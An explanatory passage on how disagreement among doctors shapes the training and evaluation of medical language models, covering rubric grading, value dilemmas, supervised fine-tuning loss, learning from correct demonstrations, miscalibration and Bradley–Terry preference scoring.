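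The uncertainty labels nevertheless explain only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors split, so they predict individual cases poorly. Doctors agreed on 72% of the cases with reducible uncertainty and split on 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty.

The effect on the total is larger than 3% might suggest. If doctors had split on only 13.2% of the cases with reducible uncertainty, the total number of splits in the table would have been almost a third lower. This calculation assumes that the missing information caused all of the extra disagreement, which may not be true. Borgohain and Mariathas did not adjust this comparison for the criterion, and a criterion such as "asks for missing facts that would change the advice" may be harder to apply when there are several facts to ask about.

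The labels don't show whether different values cause disagreement, because they don't record which cases involved a conflict of values. Some of the splits on prompts with no uncertainty may have come from different values, and others from different readings of the criterion or from occasion noise.

Researchers also use the word "irreducible" in different ways. *ClinAlign* (2026), which sorts health questions by urgency and uncertainty, uses it for anything that a conversation can't resolve and that needs an examination or a test. By that definition, whether a child has fluid behind the eardrum would be irreducible, although a doctor with the child in the room could check in a minute. The HealthBench result concerns ambiguity in the medicine itself, so it doesn't show that doctors agree whenever a chat leaves a question unresolved.

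### Fifty dilemmas with no third option

Doctors split much more often when they have to choose between two defensible treatments. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues created VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 medical dilemmas with two options each, for *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026). In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. Her parents want all treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the procedures have become disproportionate. Hospital policy and the law allow the doctor either to continue intensive care or to remove the breathing tube and keep the baby comfortable.

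Each option in a dilemma serves some values at the expense of others. Chandak and colleagues used four values from medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in the patient's interest (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and treating people fairly (justice). They designed the cases to have no obvious compromise and to include a reason the decision cannot wait. They also included what the patient or family wants in the text, so the doctors don't have to guess.

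A language model, GPT-5.2, drafted the cases from published ones, and 287 drafts passed automatic checks. Physicians had time to review 110. One physician could approve, edit or reject a case, and a second then approved or rejected it without knowing the first one's assessment. They rejected 60 cases, commonly because the decision depended on medical evidence instead of values, or because it was clear who had the right to decide. They had edited 24 of the remaining 50.

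Twenty-five doctors practising in the United States then chose an option in every case. Their *Fleiss' kappa*, which measures agreement among more than two judges and corrects for chance, was 0.244. Two of them picked at random would have disagreed about 38% of the time. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of the votes, and the median level of disagreement corresponded to a vote of 18 to 7.

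Chandak and colleagues kept only cases on which they expected reasonable doctors to differ, so these results don't show how often doctors face such dilemmas. Even with that selection, more than 70% of the panel chose the same option in the other 26 cases. The panel was a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres.

Everyone on the panel read the same facts, so different values are a more likely explanation here than missing context. But two doctors might also make different estimates of how disabled the baby would be if she survived. And each doctor judged each case only once, so some of the votes may reflect occasion noise.

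Physicians also disagree about which values an option serves. Eight physicians relabelled the options without seeing the original labels, and any two of them gave the same label only 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a value at all, rather than whether it helped or harmed that value.

### Grading a criterion and choosing a treatment

The HealthBench and VALUEPRISM results are compatible partly because the doctors had different tasks. A HealthBench doctor checks an answer against a criterion, and some criteria give points for admitting uncertainty. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a prompt in which the user demands a final answer about the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. An answer earns five points for hedging appropriately, so two doctors who suspect different causes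 can both award those points.

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which uses criteria of this kind to train a medical model, gives a similar example. A user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea as a treatment for mild depression. An answer gains seven points if it discusses the clinical trials and conveys that the effect is uncertain, and loses ten if it claims that the tea works as well as antidepressants. Two doctors could easily give the answer the same score even if only one of them would suggest the tea to a patient.

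The HealthBench cases with uncertainty labels may all have had criteria about uncertainty. Doctors split on 19.2% of those cases overall, the same rate as for the hedging group.

The doctors in VALUEPRISM could not hedge. If an answer said that antibiotics and waiting are both reasonable for the two-year-old, Dr Cole and Dr Shah could both approve it. If they had to choose between A and B, they would choose differently. Judges face the same forced choice when the two answers in a preference pair recommend different treatments and ties are not allowed.

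The cases were also difficult for different reasons. Irreducible uncertainty in HealthBench is about medical facts, and doctors can share it, as Dr Cole and Dr Shah do in the last row of the table. VALUEPRISM presents conflicts between values, which doctors may weigh differently. Because the two studies differ in both task and type of difficulty, we can't tell how much each affected the results. An experiment could separate them by asking the same doctors both to choose between treatments and to grade a hedged answer about the same cases. Until someone does this, agreement on a criterion is poor evidence that doctors would recommend the same treatment.

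### Language models choose the same option almost every time

Chandak and colleagues also put the 50 dilemmas to 12 language models in January 2026. They asked each model about each case ten times, with some randomness in its word choice, so the recommendations could have varied, but they mostly didn't. Eleven of the 12 models made the same choice all ten times in at least half of the cases. For the median model, at least nine of the ten choices matched in 82% of the cases.

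If a model's recommendations had reflected the division among doctors, a case that split the panel 15 to 10 would have produced about six recommendations one way and four the other. The models' recommendations also didn't vary more on the cases that divided doctors most. The correlation between the doctors' disagreement and a model's variability averaged −0.005 across the models and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

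The original prompt told the models to recommend one of the two options, which might have made them more decisive. Chandak and colleagues removed that instruction and retested ten of the models. About 99% of the responses still recommended one option, and the recommendations were almost as consistent as before.

The researchers also tested whether models respond to the details of a case, using GPT-5.2 and two models that were not among the original 12, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three models departed from the usual choice 3% of the time when the researchers repeated the original wording and less than 9% of the time when they reworded the cases. This rose to 23% when they reversed the values in a case, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment.

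In July 2026, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was even more consistent, making nearly uniform choices in 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. The two models favoured different options in six cases, so a patient with the same dilemma could get different advice after an update.

The models' written explanations were more balanced than their choices, usually covering values on both sides before recommending one option. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between how much priorities varied among the models and how much they varied among the doctors. Four models gave autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the panel as a whole. A patient who consulted several models might therefore encounter a range of views, but someone who used only one would miss most of that range.

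Ten responses from one model are not directly comparable with single votes from 25 doctors, because one doctor who faced the same dilemma ten times might be just as consistent. The study did not test this. In practice, though, families who use the same model will mostly receive the same recommendation, while families who see different doctors may not. The study also can't show which stage of training made the models so consistent, because it tested only finished models.

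## What does a model learn from a fixed set of good examples?

If the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning contain two kinds of advice, the model learns to give both, in roughly the proportions found in the demonstrations. It learns to give everyone the same kind if somebody removed the other before training, for instance by keeping a single approved answer for each prompt.

### The loss and its lowest point

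Training lowers a number, the *loss*, that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. For SFT, the loss on one demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated answer. A model writes one word at a time, so this probability is a product with one factor for each word, and its logarithm is a sum. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets it out in this form:

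$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the demonstrated answer and *y*ₜ is its *t*-th word. Suppose the answer is "Watch and wait", and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02, using natural logarithms. If training raises the first probability to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.69. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs* (2026) uses the same loss for medical answers. Only the words of the answer count towards the loss, not those of the question.

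Now suppose that ten paediatricians each answer the parent's question about the two-year-old. Six write answer A, which advises waiting, and four write answer B, which advises antibiotics now. To keep the sums simple, treat A and B as single texts and assume that the model never writes anything else. If *q* is the probability it gives to A, the average loss over the ten demonstrations is

$$L(q) = -0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log (1-q)$$

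This is lowest where 0.6/*q* = 0.4/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.6. If a panel had kept only answer A, the loss would be −log *q*, which keeps falling as *q* approaches 1.

| Probability the model gives to A | Average loss with all ten answers | Average loss with only A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | **0.673** | 0.511 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

With all ten answers, a model that is nearly certain of A does much worse than one that splits its probability 60/40, because each B adds heavily to its loss. The same reasoning works for any number of answers. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the data.

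Six doctors who advise waiting would write six different texts, so the 60/40 split describes the advice, not the wording. Most prompts in a real training set appear only once, with one answer, but the set as a whole can still preserve disagreement. Suppose a thousand parents send nearly the same message, and a different doctor, picked at random, replies to each. About 600 replies will advise waiting and 400 will advise antibiotics, and a model that can't distinguish the messages will learn roughly 60/40. But if the same panel of ten votes on every reply, it will approve waiting every time. So a set with one answer per prompt loses the disagreement when somebody selects all the answers by the same rule.

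A model that has learned 60/40 still gives each parent only one answer, with no sign that doctors disagree. If a developer sets it to always pick the most probable word, nearly every parent will get A. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that matching the proportions is the right aim. Where there is no clear consensus, they would prefer a fuller answer that reflects the model's uncertainty. SFT can teach a model to give such answers too, if somebody writes examples of them.

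### What the ten answers leave out

A demonstration shows what a doctor wrote but not what else the doctor would have accepted. Very different opinions could lie behind the same six As and four Bs:

| Opinions of the ten doctors | Accept A | Accept B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts both | 10 | 10 |
| Each doctor accepts only the advice they wrote | 6 | 4 |
| Those who wrote A also accept B, but those who wrote B reject A | 6 | 10 |

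SFT produces the same model in all three cases. The first row is plausible for American doctors, whose guideline allows both options, and their split may reflect only habit. In the last row, more doctors would accept the less common answer. How often doctors write an answer is therefore a poor guide to how many would approve it.

The ten answers also don't show how bad a bad answer would be. None of the doctors forgot to mention pain relief, and none told the parent to ignore a fever of 40 °C. Both mistakes have a frequency of zero, although omitting pain relief is minor and the advice about fever is dangerous. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, minimising the loss lowers the probability of every text that isn't in the data, regardless of how harmful it is. The model may still have learned from its earlier training that ignoring a high fever is dangerous.

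Nobody wrote answer D, which asks about the fever and the child's history before giving any advice. All ten doctors might prefer it to their own answers if they saw it, but we could learn this only from a vote, not from the demonstrations. A busy doctor might never think to write D, so we can infer little about its quality from its absence.

### A simple doctor or a simple standard

Demonstrations leave all this out, but Joshi and colleagues show mathematically that a model may not need to learn which answers are acceptable in order to give one that is. In their setting, each question can have a huge number of correct answers, and the learner has to produce only one. A *standard of correctness* is a rule that determines whether any given answer to any question is correct. The learner doesn't know the true standard. It sees questions, each with one correct answer, and nobody tells it whether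 its own answers are right.

The learner succeeds if its answers are correct almost as often as those of the *demonstrator*, the person or group who wrote the examples, even if the answers themselves differ. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a mathematics olympiad, where any complete solution earns full marks, whatever its method, wording or punctuation.

No learner can generalise from examples without assuming something about where they came from. Earlier theory assumed a simple demonstrator, meaning one whose way of choosing answers comes from a limited list. Under that assumption, it works well to choose the way of answering that makes the demonstrations most probable, as SFT aims to do. If the demonstrator is always correct, the learner's error rate shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length divided by the number of demonstrations.

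Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the standard is simple. The rule for what counts as correct comes from a limited list, but a demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. For an always-correct demonstrator, this is a strictly weaker assumption. Suppose there are 100 questions with two correct answers each. There is only one standard to learn, but each time a question is asked, one doctor might always write the first answer, another might always write the second, and another might alternate. If a doctor can have any of these three habits on each question, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of habits, more than 10⁴⁷. A learner that has to reproduce a doctor's habits therefore has far more to learn than one that only has to answer correctly.

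In an extreme case, every answer to every question is correct. A learner can then answer perfectly without seeing any demonstrations, but Joshi and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrations guarantees that it can reproduce a particular demonstrator's choices. There could always be twice as many questions as demonstrations, and the demonstrator's answers to the unseen ones could be arbitrary.

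### How training on likelihood can fail

Choosing the most probable explanation of the demonstrations can go badly wrong when only the standard is simple. The simplest counterexample in Joshi and colleagues' proof has two possible answers, A and B, and two candidate standards: a strict one under which only A is ever correct, and a lenient one under which both always are. The strict standard is the true one, so the demonstrator always writes A, but this also fits the lenient standard.

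Now suppose the learner can choose any way of answering that at least one of the two standards would approve, as long as it makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. That probability depends only on its answers to the questions in the training set, so a learner that answers A to those questions and B to all others gets a perfect score. If there are 10,000 equally common questions and 100 demonstrations, this learner will be right at most 1% of the time.

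However, a learner that always answers A gets the same perfect score. The proof shows that likelihood doesn't rule out the bad learner, which is much weaker than showing that training would produce it. A real language model that had seen A a hundred times would very probably write A for the next similar question.

Joshi and colleagues show that learning can also fail when the learner has fewer options, say one per standard, each choosing evenly among all the answers that its standard accepts. Suppose there is just one question. A narrow standard accepts ten answers to it, a broad one accepts 11, and the only answer they share is A. The broad standard is the correct one, and the demonstrator always writes A. The option based on the narrow standard gives A a probability of 1/10, while the one based on the broad standard gives it 1/11, so the narrow standard has the higher likelihood. After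 20 demonstrations its likelihood is higher by a factor of (11/10)²⁰, or about 6.7, and the factor grows with more data. The learner therefore chooses evenly among the narrow standard's ten answers, and only one in ten of the answers it gives is correct.

In this case, copying the demonstrations would have worked perfectly. The learner fails because neither of its two options is a demonstrator who always writes A. Both counterexamples show that fitting the demonstrations does not guarantee correct answers, even when every demonstration is correct and there are only two standards to choose between. They don't predict what SFT on a large language model will do, because SFT is less restricted.

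### A learner that succeeds from demonstrations alone

Joshi and colleagues then describe a different learner that does have a guarantee. It keeps a list of candidate standards and gives each a weight, starting at 1. For every question in the training set, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks the answer with the most support, adding up the weights of the standards that accept each answer.
2. It looks at the demonstration and removes every standard that rejects it.
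3. It doubles the weight of every standard that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.
4. It leaves the remaining weights alone.

Suppose there are ten candidate standards for the ear-pain question. Five accept only A, three accept only B and two accept both. A has a total weight of 7 and B has 5, so the learner answers A. The doctor's demonstration is B. The learner removes the five standards that accept only A, doubles the weight of the three that accept only B, and leaves the other two unchanged. The total weight falls from 10 to 8. The demonstration doesn't show whether A was wrong, because both answers might be correct, but the learner would now answer B.

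The proof that this works is short. The learner always picks the answer with the most support, so the weight it adds by doubling can never exceed the weight it removes, and the total never rises above the number of standards on the original list, *N*. The true standard accepts every demonstration, so the learner never removes it. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the true standard rejects the learner's answer and its weight doubles. After *M* mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't be greater than the total, so

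$$2^M \le N, \quad \text{which means} \quad M \le \log_2 N$$

With 1,024 candidate standards, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however many questions it sees. Without the doubling step, a learner that only removes standards and takes a simple majority vote among the rest can make at least 511 mistakes with some lists of that length. In the strict-and-lenient example, the new learner makes no mistakes, because both standards accept A and only one accepts B.

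A learner can still learn from imperfect demonstrators if it lowers a standard's weight instead of removing it. Its answers become nearly as good as the demonstrator's, though it may need many more examples. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that these extra examples are sometimes unavoidable. Suppose only one of A and B is right, and doctors write the right one slightly more than half the time. The learner has to find out which answer they write more often. By a standard calculation, about 65 demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence if the split is 60/40, but a 51/49 split takes about 6,800. If the learner may return two answers and gets credit for the better one, it can return both A and B without finding out which is more common. That would help a parent only if somebody could then tell which of the two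 was right.

When doctors reject each other's advice, no single standard fits them all. One way to apply the theory is to score each answer by the share of doctors who accept it. If every doctor accepts only the advice they wrote, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. A model that reproduces the 60/40 split has an average score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always writes A scores 0.6, so reproducing the disagreement lowers the average score. If all ten doctors would accept D, it scores 1. The learner can pick D even though nobody wrote it, as long as D meets the standards with the most weight. However, the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as the doctors' own answers.

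*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) also studies prompts with many acceptable answers. It compares three kinds of feedback and finds that when no candidate standard fits the data perfectly, the kind of feedback determines how fast the extra mistakes can accumulate. So a guarantee that assumes every demonstration is correct may not hold when the demonstrations come from doctors who disagree.

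Nobody can yet run Joshi and colleagues' learner on a language model, because it has to store a weight for every candidate standard. If the standards are all the possible settings of a neural network with a billion 32-bit parameters, there are 2 to the power of 32 billion standards. The limit on mistakes would then be 32 billion, which is too high to be useful to a developer. Joshi and colleagues hope for a practical approximation, but leave open whether one could compete with SFT.

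Still, the result shows that "cannot" is too strong as a claim about demonstrations in general. A learner can give acceptable answers after seeing only a fixed set of good examples, if the true standard is on a manageable list. The claim is more accurate about learning the judgement behind the examples. The learner succeeds by choosing answers that would do well under many standards, without working out which one is true, and Joshi and colleagues suspect that demonstrations alone may not be enough to recover a good way of scoring answers. A model could learn to write A and still be unable to tell reliably whether B is nearly as good or much worse.

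### When the expert knows more than the model

So far, the doctors and the model have had the same information about the child. If the doctors know something that the model doesn't, imitating them can teach it to guess. An early statement of this argument is *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. *Behaviour cloning* means training a model to make an expert's recorded actions more probable, and SFT is one example.

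Suppose the doctors agree completely. They examine each child's ear, prescribe antibiotics if the eardrum is bulging badly and wait if it isn't. Four children in ten have a badly bulging eardrum. The training set contains only the parents' messages, which don't mention the eardrum, and the doctors' advice. It will be 60% A and 40% B, just as if the doctors had disagreed. If *h* is what the doctor saw, the probability that the model learns for B is

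$$p(B \mid \text{message}) = \sum_h p(h \mid \text{message})\, p(B \mid \text{message}, h) = 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4$$

The essay points out that answering with these probabilities is equivalent to guessing the hidden fact and then acting as though you had observed it. The model will tell 40% of parents that their child needs antibiotics, as confidently as a doctor who has examined the child, but without knowing which children have a bulging eardrum. Its advice will match an examining doctor's for 52% of children, which is worse than the 60% it would achieve by always advising parents to wait.

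The doctors had no reason to ask about the eardrum, so the demonstrations contain no such question and the model doesn't learn to ask one. The essay argues that a model trained this way asks for information as often as the expert did, which is too rarely if it has less information than the expert and too often if it has more. The same thing can happen when the model and the expert have the same facts but different abilities. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates will use a calculator too rarely, and nothing in its answers will show that it is guessing.

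Developers could put everything the doctor knew into the prompt, but the essay considers this impractical because so much of what people know goes unstated. They could also ask doctors to answer from the parent's message alone. The answers would then not rely on what a doctor knew about the eardrum, though the doctors would still know more medicine than the model. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning could help, since a model that is wrongly confident receives less reward, but warns that a flawed reward causes other problems.

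### Do experiments support the argument?

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested a related idea with trivia, varying how many of the training examples contained facts that the model didn't already know. The model learned those examples more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it gave more false answers, in proportion to the number of new facts learned. This is what we would expect if learning to state unfamiliar facts taught the model to make things up.

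Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the test and looked for the cause. They trained small language models on 8,000 facts that the models had already learned and 8,000 that were new to them, then tested them on other facts learned beforehand. In the model they report in detail, accuracy on these other facts reached 93% early in training and fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When they trained it only on familiar facts, accuracy ended at 96%. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others.

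To test whether a habit of guessing caused the damage, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts about places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes for names. The models forgot more and more as the number of new facts about realistically named places grew, but they forgot almost nothing when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts. A habit of guessing can't explain this difference, because both sets of facts trained the models to state things they hadn't known. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a main cause of the forgetting is interference, in which a new fact disturbs the model's internal record of similar old ones.

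Interference can also be reduced. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its predictions drifted from those of an earlier copy. This reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 percentage points to two, and the model still learned the new facts. On Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers, the same penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

Kaplan and colleagues measured forgetting, counting only wrong answers to questions that a model had previously answered correctly. None of this refutes the essay, which is about things the model never knew. A model could remember every old fact and still guess about the eardrum. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises 2024 research that is closer to the essay's argument. In that research, a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitated the answers that had accompanied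 unfamiliar questions in training. A model trained on confident answers to such questions would therefore learn to answer confidently when it didn't know, while one trained on answers more like D might learn to ask.

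## What does a comparison record that a good example does not?

A comparison can show that doctors prefer an answer that none of them would have written. The ten demonstrations contained neither answer D nor advice to ignore a fever of 40 °C, so they could not show which was better. In comparisons, nine of the ten doctors might choose D over A, and all ten would reject the advice to ignore the fever.

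### From votes to scores

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment". He reasoned that a person's impression of a thing varies a little from one occasion to the next, so two things of similar merit will sometimes change places. The more often they do, the closer together they must be. A researcher can therefore place things on a scale without asking anyone for a number. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that developers now use to train reward models. Each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

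$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 1 has a probability of 0.73. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) explains that this scoring differs from counting wins because the model estimates all the scores together from all the comparisons. Beating a strong rival raises an answer's score more than beating a weak one.

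Fitting the scores means lowering a loss, as in supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, give the usual loss for one preference pair:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

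Now suppose that six of the ten doctors prefer A to B. If *p* is the probability that the formula gives to A winning, the average loss over the ten votes is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*). This is the same expression as for six demonstrations of A and four of B, and it is again lowest at *p* = 0.6. The scores then have to satisfy

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln\frac{6}{4} \approx 0.41$$

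If nine of the ten prefer D to A, the same calculation gives a difference of ln(9/1), or about 2.20. Setting B's score to 0 puts A at 0.41 and D at 2.60. Nobody has compared D with B, but the formula predicts that D would win 93% of the time, because the odds multiply to 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1. That prediction depends on the assumption that all the votes fit on one scale.

Ten votes is also a very small sample. A 6-to-4 result gives a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for the share of all doctors who prefer A, so the 0.41 could easily have the wrong sign.

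D can appear in a comparison because a language model, not the judges, usually writes the answers. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes the common procedure, in which developers generate a few answers to each prompt and have people compare them. Judges therefore see the model's mistakes, including some that no doctor would make in a demonstration. But if the model never produces an answer like D, judges can't choose it.

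### How subtraction removes strictness

Suppose Dr Shah, who is strict, and Dr Cole, who is lenient, each grade two answers out of ten:

| | Answer A | Answer D | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Shah | 5 | 6 | D |
| Dr Cole | 8 | 9 | D |

Dr Shah's and Dr Cole's grades differ by three points, but both doctors think D is better. If a developer had asked Dr Shah to grade only D and Dr Cole to grade only A, A would have won by 8 to 6, the opposite of what both doctors think. A comparison avoids this because each doctor's strictness affects both answers equally and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It also doesn't matter whether a doctor spreads grades from one to ten or keeps them between six and eight, as long as the order is the same.

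The same subtraction removes information that a developer might want to keep. Han and colleagues show that a term shared by every answer to a prompt drops out of the formula, so adding 100 to the scores of A, B and D changes no prediction. A score of 2 for an answer about ear pain therefore can't be compared with a 2 for an answer about headaches, and no fixed score marks where an answer becomes safe to give.

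Borgohain and Mariathas calculated that strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the HealthBench grades, so comparing responses would have cancelled little of it. Pattern noise remains when one grade is subtracted from another. For example, Dr Cole's dislike of waiting lowers her opinion of A but not of B, and so changes her vote.

Differences in strictness may matter more in other fields. In *SmartPlus*, four specialists graded the blood vessels in images of premature babies' retinas. Agreement between pairs of specialists, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. *SmartPlus* attributes some of the variation to specialists drawing the lines between grades in different places. Asking them which of two retinas looked worse would avoid that problem.

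Clinicians can still disagree when only the order counts. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares rankings of the same clinical AI system's outputs based on different clinicians' grading criteria. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Across seven experiments, the median tau between two clinicians ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. If there were no ties, those medians correspond to opposite orders for about 21% to 31% of pairs of outputs.

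### Do people agree more when they compare?

Several research groups have collected both grades and comparisons of the same material. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 art experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting. The experts rated 50 paintings in their specialty from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition. They also compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on each quality.

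In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time and, in another format, choose the better of two translations. The same three translators judged each text in both formats.

Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two language model answers and then choose between them. The ratings had already appeared in *HelpSteer2* (2024). *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, reports how often three raters agreed on which of two responses was better and how often they agreed on a separate yes-or-no measure.

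| Study | Measure of agreement | Judged singly | Compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, paintings | Kendall's *W* | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.218 | 0.238 |
| Song and colleagues, English to German | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| *HelpSteer2* ratings, then Wang and colleagues | Weighted Cohen's kappa | 0.465 | 0.489 |
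| *AttuneBench* | Percentage agreement | 74.6% | 57.6% |

All four measures equal 1, or 100%, when agreement is perfect, but figures in different rows are not otherwise comparable.

The art experts show the clearest gain in agreement. Differences in strictness can't explain it, because Kendall's *W* compares only the order in which each expert ranks the paintings. One likely reason is that a five-point scale has too few points to separate 50 paintings. Another is that each expert rated a painting once per quality but compared it with about 24 others, which would average out some occasion noise. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements.

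Asking translators only to choose the better of two translations hardly improved agreement. It rose further, to 0.251 and 0.359, when they saw both translations and also marked the errors in each. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas translators who only pick the better translation have to weigh accuracy against style and may do so differently from one another.

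The gain in agreement in Wang and colleagues' data is too small to mean much, since the two scales had different numbers of points and the annotators had just rated the answers they were about to compare. They did find that annotators make finer distinctions when comparing. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. In *AttuneBench*, agreement was lower for comparisons, with kappas between −0.02 and 0.23, than for the yes-or-no measure, with kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. The two questions may not have been equally hard, and there were only three raters, but the result is enough to rule out any general law that people agree more when they compare.

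People can also reach a different verdict when they compare two responses than when they rate each one separately. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons independently and found that the two conflicted in 58% of 500 pairs. That figure includes pairs with equal ratings but a clear winner in the comparison, and most of the conflicts involved answers that people saw as close in quality. But in some cases, people gave a denser answer the higher rating and then chose the more accurate one when they saw both. Wang and colleagues found a much closer match, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the preference. However, their annotators gave both verdicts in one sitting, and the correlation was calculated from averages of the three most similar judgements.

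### Is judging easier than writing?

Lambert answers his question to students in the same lecture, writing that it is "far easier to judge than to generate". The lecture cites no study to support this claim, though it is plausible for a poem about a goldfish and for answer D.

People are much less likely to choose the better answer when the worse one contains an error that is hard to see. In the conclusion of the Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo give the example of computer code that works but has a subtle flaw that a non-expert can't detect. Medical advice has the same problem. Suppose answer B recommends an antibiotic but puts the decimal point of the dose in the wrong place. A doctor writing B would have looked the dose up or left it out, but a doctor comparing B with A doesn't need to do either, and may choose B because it is clear and well organised.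 Training on that choice then makes the model more likely to give the wrong dose.

Song and colleagues' study gives some idea of how often professional translators overlook errors. Two translations of a text sometimes contained the same error, which a translator should have marked in both. When translators saw one translation at a time, they marked only 27% of these shared errors in both translations from Chinese to English, and 45% from English to German. When they saw the two translations together, the figures were 68% and 79%.

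Comparing two texts therefore seems to make people more careful, but these translators were also marking errors. A vote alone can't record an error that both answers contain, because the error cancels out, as a doctor's strictness does. If neither A nor B mentions pain relief, no number of votes between them will teach the reward model that it is missing. Comparing also gets harder as the texts get longer. In the side-by-side formats, translators agreed most on the shortest passages, and the passages averaged only 32 English words in one language pair and 72 in the other, while an answer to a medical question can run to several hundred.

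Judging an answer may well be quicker than writing one, and it takes less skill. But whether the judgement is right depends on whether the judge can spot the mistakes.

### What one vote leaves out

Neither a single vote for D over A nor the vote count records how much better D is. The difference of 2.20 means that nine doctors in ten preferred D, but each of the nine might have found it only slightly better, while the tenth thought it far worse.

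Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Almost everyone will choose the better answer in each pair, so the Bradley–Terry formula assigns both pairs the same large difference in score.

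A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, which matters when a developer has to choose between better answers to one prompt and better answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one model that corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and a rival that is better on two other prompts by 0.2 units each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no training method that uses only which answer won can always find the model the developer would prefer.

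To measure how much a preference matters, one study asked people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five people did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and it took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. This is good evidence that the amounts were more than noise, but weaker evidence that they measure importance, since a model trained on amounts has an advantage in predicting them and nobody had to pay.

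Another way to record strength is to offer graded options, such as "slightly better" and "much better". But *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that reducing graded comparisons to a plain choice can improve the ranking recovered from them. According to Lambert, almost all developers discard the grades anyway and train on pairs of a chosen answer and a rejected one.

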